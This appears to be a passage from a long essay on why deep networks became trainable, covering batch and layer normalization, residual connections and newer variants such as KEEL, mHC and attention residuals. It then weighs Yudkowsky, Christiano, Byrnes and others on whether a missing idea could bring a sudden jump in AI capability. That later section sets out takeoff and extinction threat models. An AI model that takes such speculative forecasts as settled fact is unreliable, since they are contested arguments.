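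Suppose a unit's sums for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so line 3 turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all the unit's weights triple, the sums become 6, 12, 18 and 24, but line 3 gives the same four numbers. The overall size of the weights no longer affects the layer's output, so the exact rule for initial weights matters much less. Tripling the weights also cuts their gradient to a third, which restrains runaway growth.

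Backpropagation also has to pass through the mean and the variance. In their first experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy computed these outside the gradient step, and training diverged. The problem can be seen in a unit that adds a learned bias b to its sum before the mean is subtracted. Gradient descent raises b to reduce the loss, but the subtraction cancels the increase, so the loss doesn't change. The next step raises b again, and b keeps growing without limit.

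After training, a network's output for one image should not depend on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore replaced the batch's mean and variance with averages over the training data. During training, the output still depends on the rest of the batch, and *Normalization Propagation* (2016) pointed out that batch normalization cannot handle batches of a single example.

They tested the method on ImageNet with a version of Inception, Google's convolutional network. The table shows how many training steps, of 32 images each, the network needed to match the best accuracy of the original version.

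| Version | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| Same, with 5 times the learning rate and sigmoid units | never | 69.8% |

Ioffe and Szegedy's headline result was a 14-fold reduction in training steps, but normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came from a higher learning rate and six other changes, such as weaker regularization and more thorough shuffling of the examples. Normalization contributed to that part too, because raising the learning rate fivefold without it made the weights overflow. Without normalization, the version of the network with sigmoid activations never did better than guessing among the 1,000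 categories.

### An explanation that failed

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layers below it, and the distribution of those outputs changes whenever the lower weights change. The layer therefore has to keep readjusting, and normalization should help by holding the mean and variance of its inputs fixed. As evidence, they showed that the inputs to a typical unit in a small digit-reading network drifted during ordinary training and were much more stable with batch normalization. This established that the method stabilized the inputs and sped up training, but not that the stability caused the speed-up. A year later, *Normalization Propagation* nevertheless credited them with having "identified an important problem" and offered another way to solve it.

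In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to every unit's value after normalization. The noise had a nonzero mean and its distribution changed at each step, so the layers' inputs were less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy networks still trained almost as well as the ones with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized ones. When they added the same amount of noise to an unnormalized network, it did not train.

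They also tried a broader definition of covariate shift: the difference between a layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it. A large difference means the changes in the lower layers have made the layer's planned step out of date. Batch normalization often increased this difference. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the two gradients were almost unrelated with normalization and almost identical without it, yet the normalized network trained far better.

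Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient describes the slope of the loss only at the current weights, and if the slope changes quickly, a large step can make things worse. They measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of each step, and early in training it changed nearly 100 times less with batch normalization. They also proved a bound for a single normalized layer. Let g be the list of m gradients of the loss with respect to a unit's sums, one per example, and ĝ the same list once normalization is in place. Then

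‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (g₁ + ... + gₘ)²/m − (g · x̂)²/m)

The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would move all m sums up or down together. The second is the part that would spread them out or squeeze them together. Normalization cancels both changes, so neither term contributes to the new gradient.

The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, because it changed the supposed cause and the effect remained. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because the researchers showed that smoother loss and faster training go together but did not vary smoothness on its own. Their classifiers also trained without batch normalization, reaching 80 percent test accuracy compared with 83 percent with it, so the experiments are better evidence of why it speeds up training than of why some deep networks fail without it. Dividing by other measures of size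 worked about as well as dividing by the standard deviation, even though the inputs then shifted more than in an unnormalized network. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the benefit of batch normalization "might be somewhat serendipitous".

By 2018, most deep learning models used batch normalization by default. Engineers had relied on it for three years, even though the accepted explanation of why it worked was probably wrong. A fix can appear and spread before anyone understands the failure it removes, so poor theoretical understanding of a problem is only weak evidence that its solution is far away.

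### Layer normalization

Language models mostly use a variant called layer normalization, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2016. It computes the mean and variance across all the units in a layer for a single example, whereas batch normalization computes them across examples for a single unit. The result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so the calculation is the same during training and use. According to *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025), this makes layer normalization particularly effective in recurrent networks and transformers.

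Today's language models are built on the transformer, a stack of blocks with two sublayers each. The attention sublayer lets each word draw on information from other words, and the feed-forward sublayer then processes each word separately. Each sublayer has its own normalization and residual connection.

### The degradation problem

Kaiming He's team at Microsoft had found, at the end of its work on initial weights, that a 30-layer network trained but did worse than a 14-layer one. Batch normalization did not fix this problem. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two ordinary ("plain") convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, both with batch normalization. The 18-layer network had a validation error of 27.94 percent and the 34-layer network 28.54 percent. Overfitting could not explain the difference, because the deeper network also had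 a higher training error throughout.

This is odd because the 34-layer network could in principle copy the 18-layer one by using the smaller network's weights in 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Weights that give the same training error therefore exist, but gradient descent did not find them. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the reason deeper plain networks, which lack residual connections, had higher training error. Batch normalization kept the forward signal from dying out, and the gradients measured on the backward pass were a healthy size. Training three times as long did not fix the problem. The paper conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the reason for future work.

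### Residual connections

Their remedy was to make copying the default. A plain group of layers computes some function F(x) of its input x. A residual block adds the input back:

y = x + F(x)

Training only has to push the weights in F towards zero for the block to pass its input on unchanged, whereas a plain block would have to reproduce its input through several nonlinear layers. In the 34-layer network, F consisted of two convolutional layers, and the shortcut that carried x around them added no parameters and almost no computation.

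The shortcut also changes the gradient. With one unit per layer, the slope of a plain block is F′, and the slope of a residual block is 1 + F′. For two blocks with slopes a and b, the error signal on its way down is multiplied by

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

A plain network has only the last term, ab. The residual network also has paths that skip one block or both, and the leading 1 reaches the bottom however small a and b are. If F′ is 0.1 in each of twenty blocks, a plain network multiplies the signal by 10⁻²⁰ and a residual network by about 6.7. If F′ is −0.1, the residual factor is about 0.12. In real networks, F′ is a matrix and the identity matrix takes the place of the 1. (The original design also applied a ReLU after each addition, so some of the signal was still blocked.)

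Shortcuts do not prevent the signal from exploding. If F′ is 0.5 in each of fifty blocks, the signal grows more than 600-million-fold. Dherin and Munn point out that n blocks create 2ⁿ paths from input to output and that adding them up can make the output enormous, which they see as the reason residual networks have needed normalization. Multiplying each F by a small number, such as 1/n, also works, and they used this method to train networks thousands of layers deep without normalization. In the fifty-block example, scaling by 1/50 reduces the growth to a factor of about 1.6.

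He and colleagues' ImageNet results were:

| Layers | Plain network, error | Residual network, error | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% | 1.8 billion |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% | 3.6 billion |
| 50 | – | 22.85% | 3.8 billion |
| 101 | – | 21.75% | 7.6 billion |
| 152 | – | 21.43% | 11.3 billion |

The three deepest networks used blocks of three layers instead of two. Even the 152-layer network needed less computation than the 16-layer VGG network, which used 15.3 billion multiply-adds. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 3.57 percent of the test images, compared with 4.82 percent for Ioffe and Szegedy's best system.

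The shortcuts changed the final error by 0.06 points at 18 layers and by 3.5 points at 34 layers. Testing them only on the smaller network would have shown little benefit beyond faster early training. The missing factor of two in the initial weights had likewise mattered only in deeper networks.

Adding layers eventually stopped helping. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer residual network had a test error of 6.43 percent. A 1,202-layer network had a training error below 0.1 percent but a higher test error, 7.93 percent, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

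### Highway networks

Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a similar idea earlier in 2015. A layer in their highway networks computes

y = T(x) · F(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

where T(x) is a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1 for each unit. When T is near 0, the layer copies its input, and when T is near 1, it behaves like a plain layer. The gating idea came from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory.

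Kaiming He and colleagues removed the gate from the highway network's shortcut. Their shortcut has no parameters and always passes its input through, whereas a highway layer can shut off the copy entirely. They also noted that nobody had shown highway networks becoming more accurate beyond 100 layers. On CIFAR-10, the best highway network in their comparison had 19 layers, 2.3 million parameters and an error of 7.54 percent. A 32-layer residual network matched that error with a fifth of the parameters.

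### Why shortcuts help

Batch normalization had already dealt with vanishing gradients in the plain networks that He and colleagues improved, so something else must explain why residual connections helped at 34 layers. Later work often presents these connections as a cure for vanishing gradients, which the formula 1 + F′ makes plausible, but the formula explains only why they would help a network without normalization.

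In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, Yu and Tomasi (2019) ruled out, for a simplified case, the explanation that residual connections help by letting a network represent more functions. They removed batch normalization and let each shortcut skip a single layer. Since x + Wx = (W + I)x, where I is the identity matrix, such a residual layer is the same as a plain layer with 1 added to certain weights. The two kinds of network can therefore represent the same functions, and if their starting weights correspond, they stay equivalent throughout training. But when each started from its usual weights, going from 20 to 44 layers raised the plain network's error from 12.6 to 22.1 percent and the residual network's only from 11.3 to 11.8 percent. In this setting, a residual connection amounts to a different rule for choosing initial weights. The equivalence does not carry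 over directly to He and colleagues' blocks, which have a nonlinearity inside them.

Another view treats a residual network as a collection of many shallower networks, one for each path. It rests partly on a 2016 experiment described by Dherin and Munn. Deleting a block from a trained residual network reduced accuracy only slightly, while deleting a layer from a plain network was catastrophic. Dherin and Munn derived a formula that makes this view precise, but they still call the reason depth works so well "an open question".

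### Where transformers put the normalization

The original transformer of 2017 normalized after adding the shortcut, an arrangement called Post-LN. Most large language models now normalize only the input to F, which is called Pre-LN:

Post-LN: y = LN(x + F(x))
Pre-LN: y = x + F(LN(x))

where LN stands for layer normalization. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, explain the difference with a short calculation. If x and F(x) start out at about the same size and are unrelated, their sum is √2 times as large as either. In Post-LN, the normalization then divides everything by √2, including the signal on the shortcut. After 64 sublayers, the gradient along the shortcut has shrunk by a factor of about four billion. In Pre-LN nothing touches the shortcut, so its factor stays at 1. In their tests with 64 sublayers, Pre-LN tolerated learning rates about 25 times as high as Post-LN did.

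Pre-LN has a different weakness. Each sublayer adds its output to a running total that keeps growing, so later additions are small by comparison and late layers tend to contribute little. Chen and Wei, who work at ByteDance, tried to make Post-LN trainable instead. Their design, called KEEL, computes

y = LN(αx + F(LN(x)))

with α equal to the number of sublayers. They describe this as a highway-style connection because it weights the copied input against the new output, though the weight is a fixed number and not a learned gate. With a large α, F(x) hardly changes the size of the sum, so the normalization hardly shrinks the shortcut. For 1,024 sublayers, their formula gives a total factor of about 0.9995.

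They trained models with up to 1,024 sublayers (512 blocks) on 250 billion tokens, or word fragments, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Sublayers | Pre-LN | KEEL |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 128 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 60.9 |

Pre-LN also trained at 1,024 sublayers, though it needed a lower learning rate, so KEEL made better use of a depth that was already trainable. In a separate test at 512 sublayers, KEEL's lead grew from 1.0 points at the lowest learning rate to 3.2 at the highest, so part of its value, as with batch normalization, is that it allows larger steps. However, KEEL required an extra normalization in each sublayer and had a higher loss early in training, and its gains were smaller with less training data.

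### Several shortcuts side by side

Hyper-connections, a design that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, replace the single running total with several parallel streams, usually four. Each sublayer reads a weighted mix of the streams, computes its output, and writes that output back to every stream in different proportions. The streams also mix with each other:

input: u = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄
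new xᵢ = Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + Mᵢ₃x₃ + Mᵢ₄x₄ + bᵢF(u)

The weights a, b and M are learned and can depend on the input. But the mixing matrices M multiply from layer to layer, which brings back the long product that makes gradients vanish or explode. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) address this by requiring each M to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. Such a matrix can only average the streams, so multiplying these matrices together cannot amplify the signal. The Chinese company DeepSeek used mHC in its V4 models.

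In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared mHC with ordinary residual connections in a 30-billion-parameter language model. mHC raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 59.3 to 62.9. Training took 7 to 27 percent longer, depending on model width, although arithmetic operations rose by less than 1 percent. Repeatedly moving four streams in and out of memory was a major source of the extra time. In the narrowest model they timed, the mixing and its constraint added even more time, since removing them cut the overhead from 26.8 to 10.1 percent.

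The constraint that gives mHC its name may not be why it works. When Zhang and colleagues removed the mixing and kept only the learned reading and writing, the score was 62.8, practically the same. In a stress test at ten times the normal learning rate, mHC's gradients spiked to about 1.9 million, while the version without mixing stayed stable. On a smaller model, unrestricted mixing scored 56.2, no mixing 55.4, and mHC 55.0, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' simplified design, SimpleHC, drops the mixing and reads the streams less often. It scored 63.1 and added 2.4 percent to training time at the largest width they tested.

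### Choosing among earlier layers

Attention residuals, used in the Kimi K3 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drop the running total. Each sublayer receives a weighted average of the original input and the outputs of all earlier sublayers:

hₗ = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + ... + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

where v₀ is the original input, the other v's are the earlier outputs, and the weights α are positive and sum to 1. A standard residual network is the case where every weight equals 1. Here the weights depend on how well each earlier output matches a pattern that the sublayer has learned to look for, so a late layer can retrieve an early result directly. The cost is memory, because every output has to stay available. A cheaper version, Block AttnRes, adds up the outputs within each of several blocks and lets later layers choose among the block totals.

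*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much compute each design saves. To reach the same loss, standard residual connections needed 1.35 times as much compute as attention residuals and 1.30 times as much as mHC. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. The paper's own extension, which retrieves several differently filtered versions of the earlier outputs, had a gain of 1.58. The comparisons favour this extension, so an independent test would be useful, though this concern applies less to the gains for the two rival methods.

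A simpler approach learns a fixed weight for every possible shortcut. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *ANCRe* that this made training a 1-billion-parameter model 1.85 times as fast, with less than 1 percent overhead. They also prove that, in a three-layer network without activation functions, the position of a single shortcut can determine whether the loss falls exponentially with training time t or, from some starting weights, no faster than 1/t².

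### What DepthBench measured

These studies used different models, data and settings, so their gains are hard to compare. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten designs trained under the same conditions, with the learning rate tuned for each. Each design came in seven shapes, from 16 wide blocks to 70 narrow ones, all with about 400 million parameters. If a design makes good use of depth, its loss should fall as the network becomes deeper and narrower.

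From 16 to 32 blocks, the loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782 with Pre-LN, but fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with unconstrained hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with full attention residuals. The latter two kept improving up to 70 blocks. The other designs, including KEEL, showed no consistent gain from depth. This does not contradict Chen and Wei's results. At a fixed size of 3 billion parameters, they compared a deep KEEL model with deep and wide Pre-LN models, but not with a wide KEEL model, so they had not tested whether KEEL itself performs better deep than wide.

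Wang and colleagues also skipped individual layers in trained 32-block models to see how much later layers' outputs changed. In the last three quarters of the network, skipping the earlier layer strongly changed the later layer's output in about 1 percent of layer pairs with Pre-LN, compared with 7 percent with hyper-connections and 16 percent with full attention residuals. Late Pre-LN layers are trainable, but many make small and partly interchangeable contributions.

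mHC and Block AttnRes, the versions that companies have adopted for their largest models, did well overall but lost the benefit of extra depth. In mHC, repeated averaging made the four streams nearly identical. In Block AttnRes, the layers before the first saved block total gave almost no weight to each other's outputs and repeatedly used the original input. In the 32-block model, this affected the first eight blocks, a quarter of the network.

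The unconstrained designs also have practical problems. One 500-million-parameter model with hyper-connections had exploding gradients, and at 1.6 billion parameters the design no longer improved clearly with depth, while full attention residuals still did. Depth itself also adds computation and memory use. With almost the same number of parameters, the deepest shape needed about 4.4 trillion operations to process a 4,096-token text, compared with about 3.0 trillion for the widest, and more than twice as much memory to store the model's record of that text.

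## The case that missing ideas held the field back

Most of the fixes from 2006 to 2015 fit into a line or two of code, and none of them needed a new kind of computer. In "Obvious" Insights Take Time, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that deep networks failed for so long because researchers lacked a few simple ideas. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that an idea still missing today could make AI suddenly much more capable. The history of deep networks is good evidence for the claim about the past, but the claim about the future also assumes that a fix brings a large gain in capability as soon as someone finds it.

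### A known method that failed

Yudkowsky and Soares write that someone who reads how gradient descent works might think it simple enough to try at home. That person would probably run into an error, perhaps because a weight had grown too large for the computer to store.

In a ReLU network with 500 units per layer and initial weights with a standard deviation of 1, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by about 16 (the square root of 250), so after ten layers the signal is about a trillion times too large. The gradients are also enormous, so the first training step throws the weights far off, and the next pass through the network can produce numbers too large for an ordinary 32-bit format. Dividing every initial weight by 16 prevents this.

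The essay's three fixes include smaller initial weights and ReLU. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that researchers had good reasons to prefer the sigmoid. Its output is smooth and bounded, and it has useful connections to probability theory, so someone choosing on theory alone could easily have picked the worse function.

The remaining fix is to take larger steps when a weight's gradients are tiny but keep pointing in the same direction. They credit it to Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, and their description fits RMSprop, a method that Hinton presented that year. RMSprop keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by its square root:

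v ← 0.9v + 0.1g²
w ← w − εg/√v

Here g is the gradient for the weight w, and ε is the learning rate. If g stays at 0.000001, √v also settles at 0.000001, and the weight moves by ε at every step, just as far as a weight whose gradient stays at 1. (If the sign of g keeps flipping, the steps cancel out.) Raising the learning rate for the whole network can't equalize the steps, as Hochreiter had pointed out.

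The argument then runs as follows:

1. Researchers already knew gradient descent and backpropagation.
2. Deep networks trained this way still failed.
3. The cures were small changes to the method, which the existing machines could have run.
4. Capable people worked on the problem for decades before these changes came into general use.

So a field can be one small idea away from a method that works, and not know it.

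The best evidence for step 3 comes from experiments that changed one thing and kept the hardware the same. When Kaiming He's team changed the initial weight variance from 1/n to 2/n, a one-character edit in code, a stalled 30-layer network began to train. Step 4 is also stronger than it first looks, because knowing the cause did not quickly lead to a fix. Hochreiter had worked out the vanishing gradient by 1991, yet fifteen years later LeCun was still telling an audience that backpropagation could not train lots of layers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scaling initial weights came six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943. Some of their dates are open to question, but the argument depends only on the delay being long.

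### The lesson for safety

Yudkowsky and Soares take this history to show that a simple, practical solution can exist for decades before anyone finds it, and that people can't count on finding it within two years of needing it. They do not use the history to predict a jump. They expect that "doing AI right" will require many such insights, including ones that make powerful AI safe. Developers may object that nobody can find the simple, robust solution without a few decades of trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if the errors would kill everyone on Earth, society has to stop the trials.

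This conclusion needs less support from the history than a forecast of a jump does, because it depends only on how long the fixes took, not on how much they achieved. The comparison with safety also has some force, because researchers whose deep network failed in 1995 could change something and run it again the next day, while on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a failure with superintelligent AI would leave no one to try again. But if simple ideas take decades to find, the next large advance in capability may take decades too, and the essay gives no reason to expect it soon.

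*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It site, answers the question in its title with "Probably". It compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new neutrons on average, only about one in 22,000 is left after 10,000 rounds. At 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. Both cases involve the same physical process and almost the same amount of uranium.

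They think human intelligence crossed a threshold of this kind, since human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. In AI, the missing piece might be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, or one of a dozen other things. They also write that their main argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, holds whether progress is fast or slow.

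### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky made the case for jumps at greater length in a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted that there is always an earlier version but denied that it has to be nearly as useful (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not prototypes that "flew but 80% slower". An aircraft with 95 percent of the lift it needs never leaves the ground. Similarly, an AI system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability of a system with all 20.

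Yudkowsky gave other examples in the same exchange. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added very little to existing techniques but played far better than expected from the trend, though Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overstates such breaks. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky also estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world.

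In some of these examples, such as flight, performance itself goes from nothing to something. In others, performance may rise steadily while its consequences change abruptly. Scott Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. This would not count as a capability jump, because the trend never breaks, though the distinction would matter little to the people living through it. It also doesn't require a missing idea, so the history of trainability is more relevant to cases like the Flyer, where something had not worked at all.

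### Why other technologies may be a poor guide

Yudkowsky rejects the objection that AI is unlikely to leap ahead because most technologies improve gradually. The objection relies on base rates, meaning the frequency of an event among past cases. If boats, bridges and buildings rarely made sudden leaps, a forecaster might start by assuming that AI won't either. Yudkowsky argues that whether a much better algorithm exists, and how powerful it would be, are facts about algorithms that we can't learn by studying other technologies.

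His colleague Rob Bensinger gave the fullest version of the argument in a discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues held in September 2021. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make city-destroying bombs possible. To estimate how powerful these bombs would be, he argued, that person should think about physics, and would learn almost nothing from the history of boat sizes. Bensinger compared using general base rates to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Once you know what kind of shop it is, he said, "the base rate just goes out the window". Yudkowsky endorsed the remark.

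Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that discoveries with an immediate large effect might be rare across many fields for some unidentified common reason. He would start with a probability of perhaps 5 percent and adjust it as he learned more about the particular technology. The bomb's entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise the figure, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. Richard Ngo added that old technologies also provide evidence about people. They may show, for example, that great leaps of insight are rare, or that people tend to exaggerate how much a new technology differs from an old one. Bensinger answered that neither would be much evidence of how powerful an invention will be once it exists.

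Both sides have a point, because they are estimating different quantities. The record of other technologies is some evidence of how often one idea produces a leap, but much weaker evidence of how large the leap could be. Yudkowsky also had a more personal reason for distrusting gradualism. He had spent years writing in the hope of producing more people with abilities like his own, and had mostly failed, even though it seemed reasonable to expect that many people were already close. Christiano did not see what differences between individual people had to do with technological progress (Christiano et al.), and the connection does seem thin.

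The objection to bridges does not apply to the history of neural networks, because that history is about learning algorithms, including direct ancestors of the ones in use today. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that facts about algorithms should decide the question has more reason to look at what happened when deep networks became trainable.

### Does a fix bring a large gain at once?

Even if missing ideas held the field back, finding one may not cause a jump in capability, because a newly trainable network still has to outperform whatever already works. Kaiming He's team got a 30-layer network to train by choosing the right initial weights, but it did worse than the 14-layer network they already had. Hinton's pretraining, which did the most to revive interest in deep networks, reduced the number of errors by 26 across 10,000 digits.

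Some of the fixes would also have been of little use on older computers. By the rule of six operations per connection, training a 34-layer residual network on a single image takes about 22 billion operations. LeCun's team used about 170 billion to train its entire digit reader in 1989, enough to train the residual network on about eight images. Better initial weights and ReLU would have been more likely to help early on, since both reduced errors in networks with five hidden layers or fewer.

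In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky called learning to train deep networks without vanishing or exploding signals a big insight. He conceded that the many small inventions behind it had not given their inventors huge jumps in capability at the time, except possibly the transformer. But he added that researchers in those years compared their results less systematically, which would make a jump harder to see.

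Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, gives the most detailed recent defence of the premise in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out and that language models lack. He expects a system based on it to need over 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. He thinks getting from the system's first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years.

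Byrnes expects so short a path because such a system would learn differently from language models, which imitate human text. Imitation makes them useful early but leaves it unclear how they could go far beyond human knowledge. A system that works everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games, would look useless for a long time. Few people would notice its weaker versions because existing language models would outperform them. By the time it could compete, most of the work would be done. Byrnes says anyone who expects slower progress has to name an obstacle that would let the system do impressive things and then hold it back through hundreds of person-years of work.

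Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but he gives examples of ideas that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points out that a large reward does not guarantee a quick discovery. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, carried a million-dollar prize and was still unproven when he wrote. This answers the objection that someone would already have found such an algorithm, but it does not show that the remaining work would be short. Deep learning is a poor precedent for that, since it took nine years and several more fixes to get from Hinton's pretrained digit network to the 152-layer networks of 2015.

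A new method could, however, be scaled up faster today. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), also by Alexander, notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, most of them spent scaling up. The large data centres now exist, so a laboratory could quickly give a promising new method enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. Existing computing power that current methods cannot turn into better performance is called a compute overhang.

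Alexander nevertheless expects no jump. In his account, new methods have mostly allowed scaling to continue after an old method stopped improving with more compute. The next method would then start where language models stall and improve at about the same rate, so a new idea could be necessary for further progress without changing the trend.

To support the premise, an experiment would have to compare a fix with the best rival method of its day, not with the broken network it repaired. Researchers could, for example, train networks with the modern fixes, using only the data and computing power that a laboratory had in 1995, and measure how far these networks beat the best systems of that year. A lead worth many years of progress would mean that a compute overhang had existed. A sharp break in a well-measured trend would also support the premise if it came soon after a fix and the groups involved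 had not greatly increased their compute or data at the same time.

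## The case that compute held the field back and that progress comes in small steps

Two separate arguments lead people to expect smooth progress in AI. The hardware argument is that deep networks had to wait for faster computers and larger datasets, so their progress should follow the falling price of computation. The other argument is that innovation in every field comes mostly from small gains that add up, so a single idea rarely moves performance far from its trend. If computers stopped getting faster, someone who believed only the hardware argument would expect AI to stall, while someone who believed only in small gains would expect it to keep improving as long as researchers kept working on it.

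### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks failed under ordinary backpropagation or just needed more training time. Testing this on a standard processor could have taken months, so they used a graphics card, which is built to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once. It ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast.

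They trained five fully connected networks on MNIST, with no layer-wise pretraining, no convolution and no ReLU.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The network with five hidden layers beat every published result, including a pretrained convolutional network's error rate of 0.39 percent. Training it at a fortieth of the speed would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

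Their experiment refutes the idea that backpropagation could not train more than two or three hidden layers. It is weaker evidence that compute alone had been missing, because their starting weights were also good. They drew each weight uniformly from between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of about 0.00083. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, n · Var(w) is then 0.83, close to the ideal value of 1. Their activation function, 1.7159 tanh(0.6666z), came from a 1998 paper by LeCun and has a slope of about 1.144 at zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of a small signal by

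1.144² × 0.833 ≈ 1.09

The deepest network had nine hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Over the eight steps between them, the spread of a small signal grew by about 40 percent. With ordinary tanh units and the usual starting weights of the time, the spread would have shrunk to 1/81 of its original size. So this "plain" network already had roughly the starting weights that Glorot and Bengio recommended the same year.

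It also had far more data than most earlier networks. Before each pass, the program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Hinton's pretrained network of 2006, which had an error of 1.25 percent, was trained without these distortions. The researchers did not report training the same networks for the same time on undistorted images, which they would have needed to do to separate the effects of compute and data.

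The improvement was also small. A 40-fold increase in speed helped cut the record from 39 mistakes in 10,000 images to 35. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced it to 31 by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

### Hardware that arrived in a lump

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, had used the same model of graphics card to speed up layer-wise pretraining, so in this case faster hardware made a fix more useful instead of replacing it. The earlier pretrained networks they listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. With the card, they could train one with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The speed-up ranged from 12-fold to 72-fold and was greatest for the largest networks, because large matrix multiplications keep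 more of the card's 240 cores busy.

Researchers had to rewrite their code to use graphics cards. Until 2007, according to Cireşan and colleagues, they had to express the calculations for training a network as a series of drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. Even then, moving data could take far longer than calculating with it. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a card, the job took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent. They got their large speed-ups by keeping all the weights on the card throughout training. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), LeCun credits both hardware and software tools with a great influence on the field's progress.

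The switch to graphics cards shows that compute can be the bottleneck and still become available suddenly, so progress that depends on compute isn't necessarily smooth. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grows between 100-fold and 1,000-fold each decade. At that rate, a 40-fold gain would take five to eight years, but a laboratory could get it by buying one card and rewriting its code.

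### Hinton's four causes

Hinton did more than anyone to popularize pretraining, yet he gives most of the credit for deep learning to computers and data. *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Gao, lists four causes that Hinton gave for the earlier failures: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong activation function.

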